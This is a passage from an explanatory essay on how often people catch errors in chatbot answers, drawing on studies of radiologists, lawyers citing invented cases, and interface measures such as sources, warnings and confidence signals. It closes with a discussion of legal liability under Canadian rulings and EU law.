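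For simplicity, the formulas also assume that people act on every answer they don't check, although some people doubt an answer and ignore it without looking anything up. They assume, too, that people check right and wrong answers equally often. This is close to what Yazan and colleagues observed, but a user who knows the subject could check wrong answers more often than right ones.

### Checking only what matters

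Users can prevent more harm in the same hour if they check the answers where an error could do the most harm. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers are high-stakes, such as the dose of a medicine or the deadline for an appeal, and acting on an error in one of these does ten times as much harm as acting on any other error. The error rate is 5% for both kinds of answer.

| What the user checks | High-stakes errors acted on | Other errors acted on | Total harm |
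|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 4.00 | 14.0 |
| 20 answers at random | 0.86 | 3.44 | 12.0 |
| The 20 high-stakes answers | 0.30 | 4.00 | 7.0 |
| 20 at random, with half the error rate | 0.43 | 1.72 | 6.0 |
| The 20 high-stakes answers, with half the error rate | 0.15 | 2.00 | 3.5 |

Checking the high-stakes answers cuts the harm from 12 to 7, almost as much as halving the error rate would. The total number of errors is 4.3, the same as with checking at random.

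This approach is practical because it depends on what users intend to do with an answer, which they can judge much better than its accuracy. They will still miss some cases, such as a tax deadline mentioned in an answer about something else.

At the same rates, each check catches an average of 0.035 errors (5% × 70%), so catching one error takes about 29 three-minute checks, or 86 minutes. A check is therefore worth the time only if acting on the error would cause the user more trouble than spending about 86 minutes on checking. A wrong dose could easily cause that much trouble, but the wrong year for a film probably wouldn't. If the error rate fell to 2.5%, the threshold would double to about 171 minutes, so users would have good reason to check fewer answers as chatbots improve.

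### Why vigilance falls as errors become rare

People also become less vigilant without making any such calculation. Psychologists describe two ways this happens, and they affect different parts of the formula.

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it has usually been right. It lowers v, the share of answers that people check. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report gives two reasons why people follow wrong automated advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. That belief is often correct, which makes it hard to give up.

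The low-prevalence effect lowers d, the share of errors that people find when they look. In visual searches, such as screening luggage for weapons, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

Signal detection theory shows how large this second change could be. Suppose a user compares answers with search results and can tell right from wrong with a discrimination (d′) of 1.5. If half the answers are wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting any answer that looks more like a wrong one than a right one, and she catches 77% of the errors. If only 5% are wrong, the same rule would make her reject many correct answers. She now makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting an answer only on very strong evidence, and she catches just 11% of the errors, even though her skill hasn't changed.

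This assumes that rejecting a correct answer is as bad as acting on a wrong one. If acting on a wrong answer were 19 times as bad, she would do best to return to the lower standard of evidence, catching 77% of the errors but also rejecting 23% of the correct answers. People checking a high-stakes answer should therefore reject it on weaker evidence than they would require for a trivial one.

It isn't yet clear how strongly either effect applies to chatbots. People who answered questions about short videos watched fewer of them as they got used to a helpful assistant, which looks like complacency. But errors were common in most of the experiments. Half the chatbot's answers were wrong in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, as were half of ChatGPT's solutions in the Estonian trial. Neither compared people who saw frequent errors with people who saw rare ones, so they can't show whether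 users miss a larger share of errors as chatbots improve.

Complacency alone is unlikely to cancel out the benefit of a better chatbot. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2.5% and the user in the example stopped checking altogether, she would act on 2.5 errors instead of 4.3. Her checks had caught only 14% of the errors, so stopping would let few more through. She could still end up worse off if she asked twice as many questions or trusted the chatbot with riskier decisions.

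### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

Experts are a useful test of how much checking could achieve because they know the subject and examine every case carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had invented the product and prepared the suggestions. To build trust, they made the first ten correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

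| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. In the formula, v (the share of answers checked) was 100%, because they looked at every image, but d (the share of errors caught by checking) was only about 20% to 46%. At 46%, a user who checked all 100 answers would still act on an average of 2.7 of the five errors.

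The experiment probably overstates the harm in practice. A correct suggestion presumably helped the radiologists, so the 80% is not what they would have achieved alone. They also knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. If the low-prevalence effect applies, though, rarer errors could be even harder to notice.

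Another limitation is that the radiologists had to judge the image themselves, whereas someone checking an election date can look it up. The result is therefore not a strict upper limit on what users can catch, and is more relevant to questions that a quick search can't settle, such as whether a diagnosis fits a set of symptoms.

In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 223 health professionals on a simulated diagnostic task. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

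Experts can also miss what the AI leaves out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. A voter might likewise assume there is no deadline because an AI answer doesn't mention one.

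Experts can still do better with AI than without it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. But in a trial of 50 doctors working on written cases, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to their scores (76% with it and 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains the contrast. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to repeat most of the reasoning. The trials didn't test this explanation, though it fits research cited by Liu and colleagues, in which people deferred to an algorithm more as its output became harder to verify.

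Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients, but if AI use caused the decline, d could fall over time even among experts.

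### Lawyers who didn't look

Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings make a different mistake from the radiologists. A made-up case should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because a search of a legal database won't find it. For this kind of error, t is small and d is close to 100%, so the lawyers must not have checked.

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Courts generally treat such filings as a professional failure to check sources, but three years of sanctions and publicity have not stopped them. By 23 November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In Britain, a separate tracker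 had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Hicks notes that most of the cases in the total involve people representing themselves, not lawyers. The total also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Nobody knows how many filings used AI and were accurate, so the database can't provide an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

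Training and responsibility for AI don't guarantee that a lawyer will check citations, even after a warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise it without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Brinsa reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

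The cases in that brief were real, so someone had to open each decision and compare it with the brief, which takes much longer than three minutes.

Researchers also skip easy checks. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Preprint sites, which host papers before journals review them, and journals caught only a fraction of these. A paper's authors, reviewers and editors may each assume that someone else has checked the references.

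The number of court cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth by 23 November, just over halfway through the quarter, although later additions could raise that figure. He largely credits better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful, and the count doesn't measure how much each contributed. The count could also be falling partly because AI tools now cite real cases but misdescribe them, as in the Delaware brief, and courts are less likely to notice those errors.

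## What can developers change so that less depends on the user?

Making chatbots more accurate is the most dependable change, because it also protects people who never check. Links to sources help, but few people open them. General warnings do little, and a confidence signal is useful only if it marks the answers that are wrong. Assistants that coach people through a search have so far made them search more or think harder, but have not clearly helped them get more answers right.

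### Fewer errors at the source

Developers can reduce errors through retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and writes its answer from them. Blanchard and colleagues note that a well-designed system can base its answers on a verified collection, and that an organisation can have staff review some answers before users see them. Retrieval works less well when the documents are outdated or wrong. The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested on voting questions could search the web, and 12% of their English answers were still wrong or outdated. The task is much easier for a shop's chatbot that uses only the current refund policy.

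Developers can also have the model decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues showed that most benchmarks reward guessing, and they propose scoring that penalises guessing instead. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 75% sure would lose 1.5 points on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

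A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will also withhold some correct answers, because its confidence is only a rough guide to whether it is right. In the tests by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.76. If those probabilities follow bell curves (giving a d′ of about 1), a model that gets 95 of 100 questions right would have to withhold about 15 correct answers to avoid half of its five errors. Those were older models, and a newer one might withhold fewer correct answers for each error it avoids.

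Users can do poorly even with a very accurate model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their ordinary resources. Some of this gap must have arisen in the conversation, for example because people left out a symptom or passed over the right suggestion. A developer who measures only the model's accuracy would not detect these problems.

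### Explanations and sources

Explanations make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, each with an answer attributed to a fictional language model. Half the answers were wrong, half had an explanation of up to 180 words, and half had three links to sources. The researchers had prepared the answers, explanations and links with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

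The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers sounded plausible. Sources reversed this pattern. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six.

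Developers shouldn't necessarily remove explanations, which can help when a chatbot is usually right. With half of Theta's answers wrong, people got 53% of questions right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. But if they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 71% right with sources alone, 75% with explanations alone and 77% with both. Explanations do better than sources once the chatbot is right more than about three-quarters of the time, because they persuade people to accept good answers they would otherwise have rejected. However, people would also accept 83% of the errors. For high-stakes questions, where accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting a good answer, sources alone could still be the better choice.

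Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked in all four tasks that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful people may have clicked more often, so the links themselves may explain only part of this difference. Clicking also roughly doubled the time people spent, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. The benefit would presumably be smaller in everyday use, since people clicked on a source in about a quarter of the tasks here but in only about 1% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary.

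The links were also better than many that chatbots provide. Kim and colleagues found that all were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Even so, the links made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong, and several participants said that just having sources made an answer more credible. A link to a real page that doesn't support the claim could therefore do harm, because most people would see the link and never find out that the page doesn't support it.

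Developers could make checking easier by linking each claim to the sentence that supports it and showing that sentence beside the answer. A reader could then see from the sentence that a report on disability doesn't call for abolishing stairs. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but it would remove the need to open the source, a step that most of their participants skipped.

People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves (69.7%, compared with 83.3% for consistent ones). Three of the 12 wrong explanations did so. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and the questions may have differed in other ways. The 69.7% is the more worrying figure,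 because anyone who read the Brazilian explanation carefully could have rejected it without leaving the page.

A developer could look for hidden contradictions by asking the model the same question several times and marking the claims that change. Semantic entropy, a method Blanchard and colleagues cite, does roughly this by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. It would probably catch an invented dissertation title, but a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time.

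### Warnings, highlighted words and hidden answers

A standing warning is the easiest measure for an organisation to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the evidence for it is the weakest and most mixed. In one trial they review, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better and helped people detect errors on three kinds of task. Such descriptions give users a reason to check some answers and accept others.

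The experiment with logic and estimation problems, which Bo, Wan and Anderson describe in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), compared a warning with two more elaborate measures. Participants first answered two law school admission questions and guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers varied the advice in three ways:

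- Disclaimer: a sentence at the end reminded people to verify the information.
- Highlighting: strong red marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pale pink marked those below about 61%.
- Implicit answer: the advice argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The next table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, a person counts as following the advice if their answer moved more than halfway towards it.

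| Version of the advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

The one-sentence disclaimer did best on the logic questions, where it widened the gap between following good and bad advice from 10 to 27 points. I would not rely on this result, because it had a p-value of 0.04, was one of 36 comparisons, and did not clearly recur with the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

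Highlighting mostly made people warier of logic advice in general, which is unsurprising because the colours measure word probability. A word may get a low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, as with "began" and "started", and a popular mistake may get a high one. The highlighted version was also the only one that people rated significantly lower than ordinary advice for accuracy, helpfulness and the confidence it gave them.

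Hiding the answer was meant to force people to think. It reduced reliance on bad advice in both tasks, but in the jar task, people became just as likely to follow bad advice as good. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took to make their first guess. Many probably decided that finishing the sum wasn't worth the effort. The experiment may also understate how much forcing people to think can help, because everyone, including the control group, had to answer alone before seeing any advice.

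The wording of a warning may matter too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of tissue samples with the help of a fictional AI that made systematic mistakes. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped in a second experiment, but in a third, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The task was easy to do unaided, so these results are weak evidence about questions people can't answer themselves, but developers can easily state an error rate instead of an accuracy rate. Dropping the warm tone that made people more likely to accept wrong answers would be almost as easy.

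### What if the confidence signal is wrong?

A signal for each answer could in principle do better than a general warning because it tells people where to look. The registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with AI-trained doctors, combines two cues. Above ChatGPT-5.1's advice, doctors in the treatment group see how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test questions. Beside the advice they see a colour, based on the average confidence of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) in that particular recommendation:

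- Red: average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange: it is above ChatGPT's usual accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: all three models are 100% confident.

The control group sees the same advice without the cues. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the six fictional patients.

Using three models guards against one model's overconfidence, but not against a mistake they share. The trial's errors are probably easier to detect than real ones, because researchers plant them in place of good advice, and a model that can produce the right diagnosis can flag the error. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other two models are more likely to make it too, and the advice could then be marked orange or even green. Better scores in a trial like this would therefore be stronger evidence of how doctors respond to a good signal than of whether developers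 can supply one for real errors.

An example shows how much depends on the signal. The user from the earlier calculations gets 100 answers, five of them wrong, and finds 70% of the errors in the answers she checks. A signal now marks 20 answers, and she spends an hour checking only those.

| Wrong answers among the 20 marked | Errors she catches | Errors she acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
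| 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 (no better than chance) | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

The second row shows roughly what the internal probabilities in the study by Steyvers and colleagues would achieve. A signal of that quality reduces the number of errors the user acts on by more than one without taking any more of her time, and the signal in the first row helps about as much as halving the error rate. But a careful user who previously checked every answer acted on only 1.5 errors. If an orange or green light leads her to check only the marked answers, she saves four hours but acts on more errors than before, even with the best signal in the table.

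There is some evidence that signals can have this effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good scores, because real models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

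None of the scores made people more accurate, and all four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often (73%, compared with 67% without scores). People who saw the diagram were less likely to click on a link (32%, compared with 56%) or to search the web (25%, compared with 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed clear enough for people to judge the answer from it, which would mean that it led them back to vertical reading.

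No group saw accurate scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the disappointing result is due to the models' overconfidence. The three displays also differed in both their level of detail and how the researchers calculated the scores. Still, these scores are closer to what users would get today than a signal tested on planted errors.

Even with accurate confidence scores, users still have to check answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. If ten answers are each marked 80%, about two will be wrong, and the score doesn't show which. A developer would do better to pair the score with an action, such as a button that opens the source for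 the least certain claim.

### AI as the fact-checker

An AI that checks claims for people can be very effective while they are using it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 adults in the United States and Britain through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web and that tried to talk them out of wrong answers, then judged the same items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

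Reports of the results mix up percentages and percentage points. People were 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot, as MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* confirms, but MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* gives the gain as 21 percent. The MIT News article also says that by week four people's unassisted performance had dropped by 15 percentage points from before the study. That drop is actually between two tests that people took just after talking to the chatbot.

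| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the discussion and before it | +21.3 points |
| New items just after the discussions, week 4 and week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 and week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |

The last row is the better test of whether people lost a skill, because they had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so a real decline is quite possible, but the study doesn't establish one. It does give fairly good evidence that a month of occasional fact-checking by AI taught people little or nothing.

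The 15-point drop is harder to interpret. It came almost entirely from fake items, and Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot or were tired by that stage of the session. No group did the same tasks without a chatbot, so we can't rule out that people had become bored by the third session or that the later fakes were harder.

The study also shows how readily people defer. Participants changed their minds in 81% of the conversations in which they started out wrong, and in only about 1% of those in which they started out right. Deference could produce this pattern without good judgement, because the researchers had removed the six items their system got wrong in testing, so agreeing with the chatbot was nearly always right. The study therefore can't show what would have happened to someone who was right when the chatbot was wrong.

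Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers, told MIT News that an AI that asks questions is better at getting people to learn than one that supplies answers. The evidence for this is thin. People whose conversations included more guiding questions did better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but the number of guiding questions correlated more strongly with their accuracy before the conversations (0.46). The chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

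### Assistants that guide the search

Two experiments directly tested assistants that guide people but leave the verdict to them. The first, *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), gave 261 people a search engine and one medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw ordinary results. A second also saw a summary from an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. A third saw the same wrong summary beside a "copilot", a chatbot that taught lateral reading and SIFT but would not answer the medical question.

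| Group | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| With a wrong AI summary | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| With a wrong AI summary and the copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong summary clearly did harm. The copilot may have undone some of it, but the nine-point difference between the last two groups has a margin of error of about 15 points. The copilot group was also 14 points behind the group with search results only, and the study was too small to settle whether that gap was real, so Bink and colleagues are too generous in saying that the copilot group performed as well.

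The copilot also kept people from doing what it taught. They spent about three minutes talking to it, usually before they searched, and most then opened no results. Across the experiment, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. The copilot had no access to people's queries or results, so it could only ask about them, and some people lost patience. One told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others said it made them think about how they were searching.

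The same team then tested a lighter intervention, a panel of short tips beside the search results, in *Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 170 people answered one medical question each, and about half of them had the panel. The tips appeared when they were likely to be useful. For example, anyone who had opened no result 20 seconds after their first query got a reminder that the preview text may leave out important context, and anyone who came back from a page got advice on comparing sources. Some tips included a better query that people could run with one click.

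People with the tips opened twice as many results (2.6, compared with 1.3) and made 75% more queries, but their accuracy was about the same (73.0%, compared with 73.2% without the tips). Bink and colleagues see signs of a benefit on the harder questions, but only about a dozen people with the tips answered each question, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

As in the classroom, people searched more, but their judgement improved little or not at all. A few lines of text on the screen were enough to change how they searched, which suggests that developers could prompt the habit with far less effort than schools need to teach it. The tips did less to help people work out what the results meant. Software could help with that too, for instance by showing the strongest evidence for and against a claim side by side, though it would then be making some of the judgements that these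 assistants were designed to leave to the user.

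## Who should carry the duty to check, users or developers?

Developers and the organisations that offer chatbots to the public should do most of the work of preventing errors, because they can correct a mistake once for everyone. Users should check the few answers that something important depends on, and professionals should check whatever they sign. Courts already treat businesses and professionals roughly this way, but it is much less clear who pays when a general-purpose chatbot gives a private user a wrong answer.

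### The chatbot that promised a refund

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued a well-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked last-minute flights between Vancouver and Toronto after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not actually give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

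Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the right information on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another.

The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the company was careless, that the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Whether the customer should have checked falls under reasonable reliance. The tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the answer, although the correct rule was one click away.

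Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision contains two addition errors. Its itemised fares and taxes come to a difference of $670.88, so Moffatt got $20 too little.

Companies can't safely draw a general rule from one small-claims decision. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that did might have done better. More importantly, Air Canada owed a duty of care because the passenger was its customer, and the chatbot was describing the airline's own policy. The decision doesn't settle what OpenAI would owe someone who asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares.

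Developers of general-purpose chatbots warn users about possible errors with notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but leave users to find the errors. Blanchard and colleagues think that such notices give organisations only limited legal protection, and cite the Moffatt case as an example.

Courts have been much less forgiving when a professional relies on a chatbot. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), one of the cases Blanchard and colleagues cite, a British Columbia lawyer handling a child custody dispute submitted citations invented by ChatGPT and had to pay costs and audit all their files. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to show cause in contempt proceedings over false AI-generated citations.

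These rulings are consistent with the one about Air Canada. The airline passed a statement on to a customer, and the lawyers passed statements on to a court. In each case, responsibility fell on the party that presented the statement to someone entitled to rely on it. A private user who acts on a chatbot's answer herself doesn't fit this pattern, unless the developer counts as the party presenting the statement.

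Advertising could strengthen the case for giving developers the duty to check. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, with a $193,000 penalty, for advertising without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. A company that sells a tool as a substitute for an expert can hardly expect its customers to check the answers as an expert would.

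### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, which use AI systems under their own authority. Someone who uses a chatbot for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act's definitions, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, and so has none of a deployer's duties.

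Article 4 of the EU's AI Act used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They have to consider people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they will use the system, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

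The amendment probably makes little practical difference to fluent errors, because there is little evidence that AI literacy training makes people accept fewer wrong answers. But the old wording at least required organisations to do their best to achieve a sufficient level of literacy. An employer could now probably comply by offering a course that leaves staff no better at catching errors. Neither version requires companies to train their customers.

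Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

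The Commission expects the notice to help people decide how much to trust what they read. It could help a customer who would otherwise think she was chatting with an employee. But Article 50 doesn't require the answer to be accurate, and people who open ChatGPT already know they are using AI.

One exception in Article 50 rewards checking. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, so a spell-check doesn't count. A news site can therefore either label its AI-written articles or check them itself. The rule doesn't cover answers in a private chat, because nobody publishes them.

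### Who pays when software causes harm?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), could put more pressure on developers. It counts software as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

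The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's update *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which notes that a correction moved the date forward by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must pass their own laws to put the directive into effect, and by late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

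Several provisions affect how much checking a developer can expect of users:

- Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Developers have to allow for foreseeable behaviour, which can include a user's lapse of concentration.
- Contract terms can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person.
- A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

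People so rarely open the sources that a developer would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee users failing to check answers. It could still argue that a particular user was at fault, for example for ignoring an obvious contradiction in the answer. The directive doesn't specify whether failing to check a chatbot counts as fault, so the courts will have to decide.

Many fluent errors will fall outside the directive because of the kind of harm they cause. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so someone in Moffatt's position would have to sue under other laws.

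It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answer is part of a product. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and it excludes the content of e-books and media files, so a reader would have no claim under these rules for a wrong dose in an e-book. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* suggests that AI companies might cite the EU Court of Justice's Krone judgment, which concerned a newspaper, to argue that their models' output is information too. One possible reply is that an AI model is more like a navigation system's traffic data, which the directive treats as a component of the product.

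Another reason to doubt the comparison with a newspaper is that a person wrote the newspaper's words, whereas software composes the chatbot's answer. A wrong dose could therefore be a malfunction of the software itself. The directive also states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected and harmful behaviour. But a court could decide that the user came to harm by believing information, however the software produced it. How a court rules matters a great deal for health advice, where a wrong sentence can lead directly to an injury.

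Proving a case may now be easier. CEPA's *Sue the chatbot good luck* explains that a person harmed by a chatbot would ordinarily have to prove the harm, that the company should have taken more precautions, and that its failure to do so caused the harm. Few people outside the company could do this. Under the directive, courts can order the company to disclose technical evidence. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely, the court must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise.

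### The case for developers

A developer can remove an error for all its users, including those who would never have checked. Developers can't correct errors they don't know about, and many questions are so specific that only one person will ever ask them. But developers can still lower the overall error rate, for example by giving the model better documents to work from. In the earlier example of a user with 100 answers, halving the error rate prevented about three times as many errors as doubling the checking.

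Developers also know more about where their models fail. They can test a model on thousands of questions, while a user sees one answer at a time. But they mostly learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, not which individual answers are wrong. Their knowledge is a good reason to require them to publish known weaknesses and fix the worst ones, but a weaker reason to require them to guarantee every answer.

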